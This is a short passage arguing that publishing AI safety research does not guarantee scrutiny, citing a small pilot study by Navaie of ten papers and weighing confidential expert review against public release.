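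Publishing does not guarantee scrutiny. In a pilot study, Navaie read ten papers on making AI systems safe and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to find faults in its main claim. He classified the papers alone, and ten is too few for a reliable rate. Still, two skilled critics who examine a result in confidence may test it more thoroughly than a public that never tries to test it, provided that the organisation keeping the result secret doesn't choose both critics.
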